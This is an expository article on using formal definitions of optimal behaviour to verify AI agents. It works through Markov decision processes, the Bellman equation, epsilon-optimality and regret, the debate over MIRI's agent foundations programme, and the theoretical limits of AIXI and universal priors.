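# Formal specifications of optimal behaviour as a standard for verifying AI agents

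## What it means to check an agent against a definition of optimal behaviour

A formal specification of optimal behaviour is a mathematical definition of the best an agent could do, given its goals, knowledge and computing power. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. A specification states precisely what a system must do, and verification means showing that the system meets it. A sorting program is easy to specify because a sorted list is easy to define, but an agent is harder to specify because whether an action is right depends on what happens afterwards. A definition of optimal behaviour deals with this by expressing the goal as a quantity, so that the right actions are those that make the quantity as large as possible.

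### Agents, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for each situation or, in the most general case, for each history of observations and actions. A reward is a number that scores a single step.

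Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 now. Discounting keeps the total finite when the agent runs forever. In Murphy's interpretation, the agent acts as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to an interaction that lasts about ten steps on average. The value of a policy in a given state is the average discounted total reward it collects from that state onward.

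Choosing the policy with the highest value is a special case of maximising expected utility. The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Suppose that the preferences rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles and do not flip abruptly under tiny changes of probability. Suppose also that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. Then one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. These utilities are unique up to a change of zero point and unit.

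The theorem covers whole outcomes, such as complete histories of what an agent did and saw. Expressing the utility of a history as a sum of rewards, one per step, requires a further assumption. The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals can be expressed this way, and Murphy thinks its truth depends on what one means by a goal. For example, it can be hard to tell from any single moment of play whether an agent in the video game Minecraft has sheared a sheep.

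The Markov decision process (MDP) is the simplest setting in which an agent can be checked against an exact definition of optimal behaviour. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The agent can see which state it is in. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

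### A robot with a battery

For example, suppose a robot's battery is either high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can work, which earns a reward of 2 and leaves the battery low, or rest, which earns nothing and leaves it high. When the battery is low, the robot can work, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it low, or recharge, which earns nothing and makes it high. The discount factor is 0.9.

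There are four ways to fix one action for each state, and the values of each are found by solving a pair of linear equations. If the robot always works, its value from low satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10, and its value from high is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If it works when high and recharges when low, its value from high is 2 plus 0.9 times its value from low, and its value from low is 0.9 times its value from high. Solving these two equations gives 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.53, from high and about 9.47 from low.

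| Action when high | Action when low | Value from high | Value from low |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 11 | 10 |
| work | recharge | 10.53 | 9.47 |
| rest | work | 0 | 10 |
| rest | recharge | 0 | 0 |

Always working comes out on top in both columns. But the table leaves out policies that act at random, or that look back at the whole history (recharge on every third low battery, say), and there are infinitely many of those. It would also be useless for a real problem: with 100 states and two actions in each there are 2^100 rows. The tool that gets round both problems is the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write V(s) for the best value that any policy can achieve from state s. Then, for every state,

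V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In words, the best value of a state is what the best available action earns now, plus the discounted best value of wherever it leads.

For the robot, this means four calculations. From high, working gives 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and resting gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. From low, working gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and recharging gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The larger result for each state equals the value assumed for that state, so 11 for high and 10 for low solve the equation.

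*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves two facts that turn this arithmetic into a proof of optimality. The first is that the equation has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions in any state is d, putting both through the right-hand side reduces it to at most 0.9d. Since this step leaves solutions unchanged, d must be zero. The second fact is that no policy can do better than that solution, V. Suppose an arbitrary policy, possibly random or history-dependent, acts for one step and then receives the V of the state it reaches. By the equation, its expected total is at most the V of the state it started in. The same bound holds if the policy acts for two steps, three steps, and so on before receiving V. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of that final V towards zero, leaving the policy's own value, which is therefore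 also at most V. It follows that some optimal policy assigns one fixed action to each state, a result that the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) credits to Bellman's work of 1957.

### The form of a verification theorem

Always working is optimal for the robot if the battery and the rewards behave as described. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here φ is the MDP, with its states, transitions and rewards, and ψ is the statement that the robot's value equals V in both states.

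Ordinary software verification also checks a program against a specification φ, but the program's correctness depends on a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. The designer of a robot, by contrast, knows the robot's surroundings only partly. As one option, Russell and colleagues suggest verifying that the agent acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The theorem then leaves out the real environment, which makes its conclusion weaker.

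A second difference is what the theorem is about. The battery robot's policy is a table with two entries, which an engineer can read before switching the robot on. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that agents built on large language models make their plans while running, in response to goals that nobody had stated when the system was deployed. Since there is no plan to inspect in advance, the theorem must be about the program that generates the plans and must cover every plan it might generate.

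### Four requirements that can stand in for ψ

The strictest choice is exact optimality, which requires the policy's value to equal V in every state. The robot in the third row of the table, which rests when its battery is high and works when it is low, meets this requirement in only one state. If it starts with a low battery, it earns 10, as much as any robot can, because it never recharges and so never reaches the state in which it would behave badly. If it starts with a full battery, it never earns anything. Grand-Clément calls a policy optimal when it is best for a given starting distribution and uniformly optimal when it is best for every starting distribution. Uniform optimality is the more useful standard for verification unless the verifier is certain where the agent will start, so from here on "optimal" means uniformly optimal.

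Checking exact optimality does not require knowing V beforehand. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) uses the standard test, which computes the value of taking each action once in each state and following the agent's own policy afterwards. A policy with one fixed action per state is optimal if no other action has a higher value than the policy's choice in any state. The recharging robot fails this test because its policy is worth 9.4737 at a low battery, while working once and then returning to its policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9.4737, or 9.5263.

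It fails only narrowly, though, which is acceptable for many purposes. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value falls short of V by at most a stated amount, epsilon, in every state. The recharging robot falls short by 0.47 from high and 0.526 from low, so its policy is epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.53 but not for 0.5. A proof in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy is epsilon-optimal if no single departure from it gains more than (1 − γ) × epsilon. The robot's best single departure gains 0.0526, just under 0.1 × 0.53, so we can establish the bound of 0.53 from the robot's own values without using the optimal values of 11 and 10.

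An epsilon can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises the recharging robot's shortfall from about 0.53 to about 53. Whether a shortfall of 0.53 is small depends on what a unit of reward represents, which can't be determined mathematically.

Both of these requirements suit an agent that knows its environment. An agent that has to learn will make mistakes, so theorists mostly bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with a stated reference policy. The reference is usually the best policy for the true environment, which the agent could not have known at the start. Murphy reports that in an MDP with S states and A actions that restarts every H steps, the best achievable worst-case regret over T total steps grows roughly like the square root of H × S × A × T. This is slower than T, so the average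 loss per step tends to zero.

Regret of this kind sums plain rewards over time, and it can lead to a different verdict from discounted value. If both robots start with a high battery, the one that always works earns 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, while the one that recharges earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their totals are 3 and 2 after two steps, 4 and 4 after three, and 5 and 4 after four. The recharging robot is never more than 1 behind, however long they run, and no policy does better than always working over any number of steps. The recharging robot is therefore as good as anyone could ask by the usual standard for regret, even though it chooses wrongly every time its battery runs low by the standard of exact optimality at discount 0.9. Anyone who claims that an agent is "near-optimal" needs to specify which standard they mean.

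The last kind of requirement, a safety rule, does not refer to the optimum. It forbids certain states or actions, whatever the agent might gain by them. Foster calls the set of permitted states a safety envelope, and an agent satisfies it if no policy the agent may generate ever leads outside it. When this cannot be guaranteed, one can instead bound the probability that a run of the agent breaks the rule, as *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does. Engineers write similar rules for agents used in businesses. For example, the behaviour contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) specify acceptable outcomes and outright prohibitions.

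Suppose the robot's owner adds the rule "never work on a low battery". The optimal robot breaks it at its second step. The recharging robot obeys it, and so does the robot in the last row of the table, which rests and recharges for ever and earns nothing. Safety and optimality are separate properties, and a verifier who wants both has to prove both. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a result of each kind for one theoretical design, an agent that can sometimes hand control to a set of mentor policies. The agent's regret against the best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so a run a thousand times longer cuts the bound on average regret per step roughly tenfold. The agent also never takes certain simple unsafe actions that no mentor would take. The regret bound compares the agent with the best mentor, so it guarantees good performance only if that mentor performs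 well.

### Verification and validation

The owner can also put the new rule into the model itself by deleting the action "work" from the low-battery state. The recharging robot, which fell short by 0.53 when that action was available, then becomes exactly optimal, even though its behaviour has not changed. No calculation within either model can determine which of the two the owner should have written down.

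Engineers use the term validation for this second question, whether the specification captures what people want. Russell and colleagues summarise verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?" Levine gives the example of a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities, which must either produce a proof that a computer can check or answer "unknown". If the tool returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind, verification has succeeded but the mathematician still has nothing to use.

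Validation is hard to formalise because, as Russell and colleagues note, words like "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check ψ against. A verified agent can still do harm if φ is false of the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to ask for.

### Evidence that an agent meets the definition

For the battery robot, a page of arithmetic settles everything. For larger agents the evidence comes in several forms, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish:

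- A proof about the agent's program. It covers every situation that φ allows, including those that nobody has tried, but it needs a program that people can reason about.
- A computed certificate, meaning data supplied with an answer that let a simple program confirm the answer without repeating the work. The pair 11 and 10 is one. Anybody who distrusts the method that produced it can redo the four sums.
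- Questions put to the agent about what it would choose, or which outcome it ranks higher. One truthful answer about the low battery would separate the robot that always works from the one that recharges. The answer has to match what the robot would really do.
- Observed behaviour. Watching the two robots only while their batteries are high reveals no difference between them, since both work. Murphy gives a case with a known optimum: a small language model guesses a number from 1 to 10 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes 2.9 guesses on average, and the model averaged about 3 both before and after extra training. That fits optimal play, but an average over many games could hide a bad habit in a rare position. And where the goal itself is unknown, Levine points out, the same behaviour is compatible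 with many different pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

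## The argument for defining good behaviour before building the machine

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that researchers should work out what good behaviour is before engineers build a machine to produce it. Watching what an agent does is usually the easiest way to check it, but they argue that this will never be enough for machines more intelligent than people. They wrote the paper as a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

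The argument begins with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, had to make an electronic oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the parts that seemed relevant would have had no computers near it, so nobody testing designs on the simulation would have seen this one. The assumptions φ behind such a simulation would have been false because they left out the signals that the circuit used.

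Soares and Fallenstein expect more intelligent systems to find stranger strategies, and a tester can only try situations that somebody thought of. They therefore ask for a formal understanding of precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until there is a design to examine. An engineer could have written down the battery robot's MDP and Bellman equation before anyone built the robot, then checked the finished policy against them.

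For an agent acting in the real world, we lack even a statement of the problem. Such a statement would have to specify which worlds the agent considers possible, how much weight each one gets, and how to score what happens in them. The definition of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, specifies all three, but only for an agent that is not part of the world it acts on. The statement would also have to define what "would happen" if the agent took an action that it will not in fact take.

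### Poe, Shannon and chess

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to show why it is useful to state a problem. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork but concealed a human player. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Even if the machine's own move did, the opponent's reply would not, so Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play.

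Poe was right about the Turk, and his argument was reasonable for somebody who had no idea how a chess move might be calculated. Claude Shannon described such a calculation in 1950. From the current position, the machine draws a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every legal reply, and continues until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each position a value. If the machine is to move, a position is worth as much as the best position it can move to. If the opponent is to move, the position is worth as much as the worst one for the machine that the opponent can move to. The machine then picks the move that leads to the position with the highest value. This calculation has the same form as the Bellman equation, with an adversary in place of chance. It avoids Poe's difficulty because the machine considers every possible reply,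 so it doesn't have to know which one the opponent will choose.

Nobody can run this procedure on a real game, since Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10^120. Practical programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach by a rule of thumb, such as counting pieces. The full tree defines what that score estimates, and Soares and Fallenstein write that without it, it would be hard to justify confidence in any rule of thumb. They want to define optimal behaviour for general intelligence, as Shannon did for chess.

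The analogy makes their programme look easier than it is, because Shannon already had complete rules and an agreed definition of checkmate, and lacked only a method. For an agent acting in the world, people lack the rules and disagree about what counts as success.

### What the programme's supporters do and do not claim

Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice often comes before theory, and that somebody might build a superintelligent system from methods nobody understands well, but they claim such a system would be unlikely to serve human interests. They do not expect engineers to implement the ideal procedures directly. They also think researchers could leave some of the problems to early AI systems, if people can trust the results. They leave open whether anyone can fully solve the problems they list, and concede that the work may turn out to be irrelevant.

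Rob Bensinger of MIRI writes that the aim was never to make AI systems "decision-theoretic", though MIRI's work is commonly misread that way. Decision theory is the study of what makes one choice better than another. In a passage that Issa Rice (2020) quotes in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Bensinger describes its puzzles as holes in "our current best understanding of what high-quality reasoning is". Engineers might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities without knowing any probability theory, much as evolution produced humans, but they would be unable to predict which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. Alex Altair has worked on these questions independently since 2022. *My research agenda in agent foundations* similarly explains that Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave and is not aiming for "provably-safe AGI",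 meaning artificial general intelligence with a proof of safety.

Supporters have not all given the same reason for the work. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four:

- Incidental utility: the research has some value for safety, whether or not it matters more than other research.
- Deconfusion: people who are less confused about agency will make fewer mistakes in building agents, even if no exact theory ever emerges.
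- Precise specification: a theory could be exact enough to build at least one advanced agent whose workings people understand.
- Prediction: a theory could be exact enough to take any agent at all, including an opaque neural network, and forecast roughly what it will do.

Rice and Manheim compare precise specification to the logician's "there exists" and prediction to "for all". An engineer building an agent from the theory needs only the "there exists" version, but an inspector verifying a finished network from a company that never used the theory needs something much closer to "for all". Rice mostly doubts that MIRI's researchers were aiming for that.

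In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Wei Dai, who proposed one of the decision theories that MIRI studied, doubts that people can solve decision theory well enough in the foreseeable future to do without an AI that finds and fixes flaws in its own decision-making. One participant in the discussion asked how anybody could trust an AI to remove such flaws if nobody can verify that it is free of them. Dai replied that there is no formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that if there were one, "the definition itself might have a flaw". Researchers could not rule out a mistake in the definition, however long they looked for one.

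This is the validation problem again, applied to the standard of good reasoning. Dai would rather work out how to do philosophy correctly and have AI systems apply that method, just as someone who needs to factor a large number does better to look for an algorithm than to try divisors by hand. Dai guesses that a system that starts out roughly right about philosophical method is more likely to correct itself than one that starts out roughly right about decisions, but offers little evidence for this intuition.

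### Is there a theory to find?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for a view about intelligence. Ngo thought this view lay behind the programme, but did not share it. On this view, intelligence is like momentum, which a short equation captures exactly. Ngo thought it might be more like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is essential to understanding biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

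Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that the programme did not depend on realism. Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but told critics that biologists should still want a theory of evolution. Ngo, who questioned realism in the 2018 essay, now endorses something very close to it.

Rohin Shah's objection is harder to answer because he grants that researchers may learn something true. People build complicated things in layers, and a layer is useful only if those working above it can ignore its inner workings. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about machine code. Shah argues that theories without this exactness support few conclusions beyond things closely related to them. Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* lays out the argument in three premises: it is very hard to use an imprecise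 theory to build anything two or more levels above it; real AI systems are at least that far above the mathematics of agency, since machine learning lies in between; and that mathematics will always be imprecise in the relevant sense.

One reply to Shah's objection, from a commenter on Rice's post, is that a precise theory is valuable because its users can calculate how much they lose by departing from it. The epsilon of an epsilon-optimal policy bounds this loss. A theory of ideal reasoning that gave such a bound for trained networks would meet the objection, but MIRI's theories gave none. Demski's reply draws on computer security, where confidence comes from an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and rarely from an accurate model of the attacker. A verification theorem with a short and plausible φ is such an argument, so Demski's reply seems to me the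 stronger one, provided that somebody can find a φ that is both short and true of a trained system.

### What an engineer can learn from an ideal

In a discussion of Bensinger's comments, the forum user gsastry suggested that MIRI might think of the ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 minus the ratio of the cold sink's temperature to the hot source's, both in kelvin. With a source at 600 kelvin and a sink at 300, the limit is 50%. An engineer whose engine reaches 30% at those temperatures therefore knows that it achieves three-fifths of the limit, that a hotter source would raise the limit, and that an inventor who promises 60% at the same temperatures is wrong.

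The formula does not help with designing a boiler or a seal. It is also a poor target, because an engine that reached the limit would have to run infinitely slowly and would deliver no power. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time to think is a poor target for a similar reason.

Like Carnot's limit, the battery robot's optimal values are an upper limit on performance. But they depend on a model and a set of rewards that somebody had to choose, rather than on two temperatures that anyone can measure. A safety inspector also often most wants to know what an agent does when it doesn't act optimally, and measuring how far it falls below the limit doesn't show that.

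A critic in the same discussion doubted that an ideal reasoner of this kind exists. Even if one does, the critic thought researchers were unlikely to identify it, understand it in depth and apply it to machine learning before powerful systems arrived by other means. Daniel Dewey, whom Rice quotes, similarly complains that the best existing examples, AIXI and the theory of prediction behind it, "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems". Another participant pointed out that older theories of ideal choice, including probability theory and game theory, had clearly helped people build game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. It was still unclear whether the newer work would succeed as well, and soon enough.

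Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when Carnot published his theory, so the comparison also supports those who expect practice to come before theory. Altair answers that engineers may get only one chance to make the most powerful kind of AI safe, which makes theory unusually important.

The critic instead proposed making the first powerful systems safe by improving machine learning directly, then having those systems help with the theory. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned about delegating a task that nobody has defined. People could ask an intelligent machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities, because mathematicians have defined it. Asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are" would be far riskier without probability theory to judge the answer by.

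The critics were right about timing, because trained systems arrived before the theory was finished. Levine reports that even the designers can often follow how these systems think only by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. It remains unsettled whether people can establish that such systems are safe without the theory. Demski was also pessimistic about finishing the theory in time, but was even more pessimistic about managing without it.

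### What became of the programme

MIRI says it began focusing on this research, which it calls agent foundations, in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it shifted its main effort to alignment research that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It continued to support some technical research.

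The change ended MIRI's agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. Demski (2024) writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI eliminated the team, and had been out of a job for over a month by August. The decision reflects a judgement about how much time was left, so it is weak evidence about whether the original argument was sound. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

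Independent researchers and university researchers now do most of this work, outside the institution that started it. *Golden Handcuffs* (2026) proves theorems about a design for an agent that can defer to mentors. In September 2026, Levine invited mathematicians to develop precise definitions of an agent's goals and beliefs that researchers could use to measure them in real systems. The invitation comes with a public collection of open problems.

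Levine also puts definition first, but as the opening stage of a cycle. Developers define the behaviour they want, decide how to measure it, train a system, test it and deploy it, then return to an earlier stage after each failure in use. If the makers of a content recommender want it to benefit users but measure time spent on the platform without ever defining "benefit", material that leaves people angry or addicted can score well. Soares and Fallenstein would not object to revising a definition after a failure of that size, but they were concerned with systems whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to revise anything.

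## A definition of optimal behaviour for every computable world

Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess optimally, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because those problems are hard even to define properly. AIXI, his attempt at a definition, specifies the best policy for an agent that might be in any world a computer program could simulate.

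### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle the agent acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment need not be an MDP.

If an agent is given the probabilities of its environment's responses, its best policy is the one with the highest value, as with the battery robot. AIXI is not given them, so it considers every computable environment at once. Each environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The class includes random environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. It also includes programs that eventually stop printing percepts, because no general test can identify them all.

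The agent then needs a prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter adapted it to agents. Its reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment ν to this machine. AIXI gives every environment a positive weight of 2^(−K(ν)), which falls as K(ν) rises. An environment with a 20-bit description gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description.

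Adding up the environments with these weights gives a mixture, ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

As percepts arrive, the environments that predicted them gain weight at the expense of the others. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. It obeys a Bellman equation in which the states are whole histories h:

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [ r + γ V(h, a, e) ]

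where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next, and r is the reward in e.

This equation also determines how much the agent should experiment. Suppose an agent has two levers, a discount factor of 0.9, and only two environments left to consider. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The right lever always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Pulling left forever gives a total discounted reward of 5. Pulling right once and then keeping to the better lever gives 10 in the first environment and 4.5 in the second, so the experiment is worthwhile if the first environment has a probability above 1/11.

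If the generous environment's shortest program is three bits longer than the mean environment's, the generous environment has probability 1/9 and AIXI tries the right lever. If it is four bits longer, the probability is 1/17 and AIXI pulls the left lever. Since the left lever gives the same reward in both environments, the agent learns nothing from pulling it and keeps pulling it forever, even if the right lever would have given twice the reward.

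AIXI is therefore not the best agent in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior.

### A score for intelligence

The same average can grade any agent. Shane Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure, Υ (upsilon), turns this into a number:

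Υ(π) = Σ over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν as a fraction of the largest possible value. The sum equals the value of π in the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest score by construction. A verifier could in principle require an agent's score to be within epsilon of AIXI's.

That would be weaker than epsilon-optimality because the score measures value only from the start, whereas epsilon-optimality must hold after every history. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by following a long enough table of AIXI's first moves and then doing anything at all. At a discount factor of 0.9, a table covering 44 cycles brings the score to within 0.01 of AIXI's, so an agent that behaved terribly from the 45th cycle onwards would still pass.

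### How much depends on the reference machine

In 2003 Hutter called AIXI parameter-free and gave arguments that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But K(ν) depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, and in the lever example one extra bit permanently changed what the agent did. Unlike a predictor, which learns the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

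Their first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. Suppose the agent has two actions. They design a reference machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All patterns of bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whichever one the agent picks. The agent can't learn to predict the swaps from experience, because each cycle has its own bit. Every policy therefore has the same value and is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. A verifier who used this prior would have to pass every program, including one that acts at random.

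This machine is contrived. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The second construction, the dogmatic prior, doesn't need a finite lifetime. For any computable policy π, such as always pulling the left lever, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates, an outcome they call hell. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small positive ε.

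As long as the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. The component in which leaving π leads to hell keeps its probability of 1/(1 + ε). Leaving π can earn reward only in the other component, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice while the value of π in the original mixture stays above ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI abandons π only when it expects π to earn no more than about 1% of the maximum.

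For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guessed at random would get half. AIXI learns to predict the sequence if it maximises only the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choices.

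Any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, therefore scores near the top of the Legg-Hutter scale on some reference machine, and an AIXI agent built on one machine can score near the bottom when graded on another. I think this makes a dogmatic prior worse for verification than the indifference prior. A test based on the indifference prior is obviously useless because it passes every agent. A test based on a dogmatic prior can look informative because it passes some agents and fails others, even though the choice of machine determines which ones pass.

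One could try to rule out such machines by requiring short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one. The dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.01. Translation in the other direction requires a description of π, so the rule would exclude dogmas about complicated policies more easily than dogmas about simple ones. The rule would also require choosing a standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural machine mathematically, but the distribution over machines that his method required does not exist.

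Another option is to use a standard that has no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, so as a requirement ψ, Pareto optimality over computable environments excludes no policy. If a rival does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well everywhere. Every policy has such a "buddy" environment against every rival. These environments need only finitely many states, so restricting the class to fairly simple environments doesn't help.

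### What a fixed prior still guarantees

If a developer and a verifier agree on a reference machine, the definition is precise again. Every history then has an optimal value in ξ, and a policy either attains it or does not. Whether they chose the right machine is a question of validation, and the results above show how much depends on that choice.

While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. This convergence is not guaranteed for actions it does not take, so the agent that always pulls the left lever learns that lever's value but may keep misjudging the right lever.

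Bayesian agents do better if every environment they consider is an ergodic MDP, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. Hell cannot exist in these environments, because the agent can recover from any mistake. If a Bayesian agent in this setting also looks further and further ahead, its value approaches that of the best policy.

No agent can eventually match the best policy in every computable environment. A weaker standard requires only that the average shortfall tend to zero. AIXI fails this standard, but BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration, meets it for any reference machine. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a related guarantee for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. If the agent can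 recover from its mistakes, its regret also grows more slowly than time.

These guarantees would not reassure the owner of a physical robot. An agent can meet the weaker standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since whatever it does there is optimal. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when, by its own estimate, they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

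### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI is not computable, so a verifier cannot work out its action and compare it with an agent's. Leike proves that it isn't even limit computable, meaning no program can produce guesses that are sure to settle eventually on AIXI's action. Such programs do exist for policies that fall short of AIXI by at most epsilon, for any epsilon above zero, but an observer could not in general tell whether the guesses had settled.

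Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits time and program length, but its running time doubles with every extra bit of permitted length. Genewein and colleagues report that other algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though they remain impractical.

They also suggest that training a large network to predict varied data could in principle approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and that adding planning would give something like AIXI. They say it is an open question how closely today's agents match this design, and that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Even if the match were close, a verifier would not know from it how large an epsilon to allow for a particular network.

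### An agent outside its world

AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suspect that the game is simulating the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real robot's policy is stored in a computer, which someone can reprogram and which stops if the battery runs out. AIXI can consider environments in which rewards cease, but it cannot represent damage to its own decision-making.

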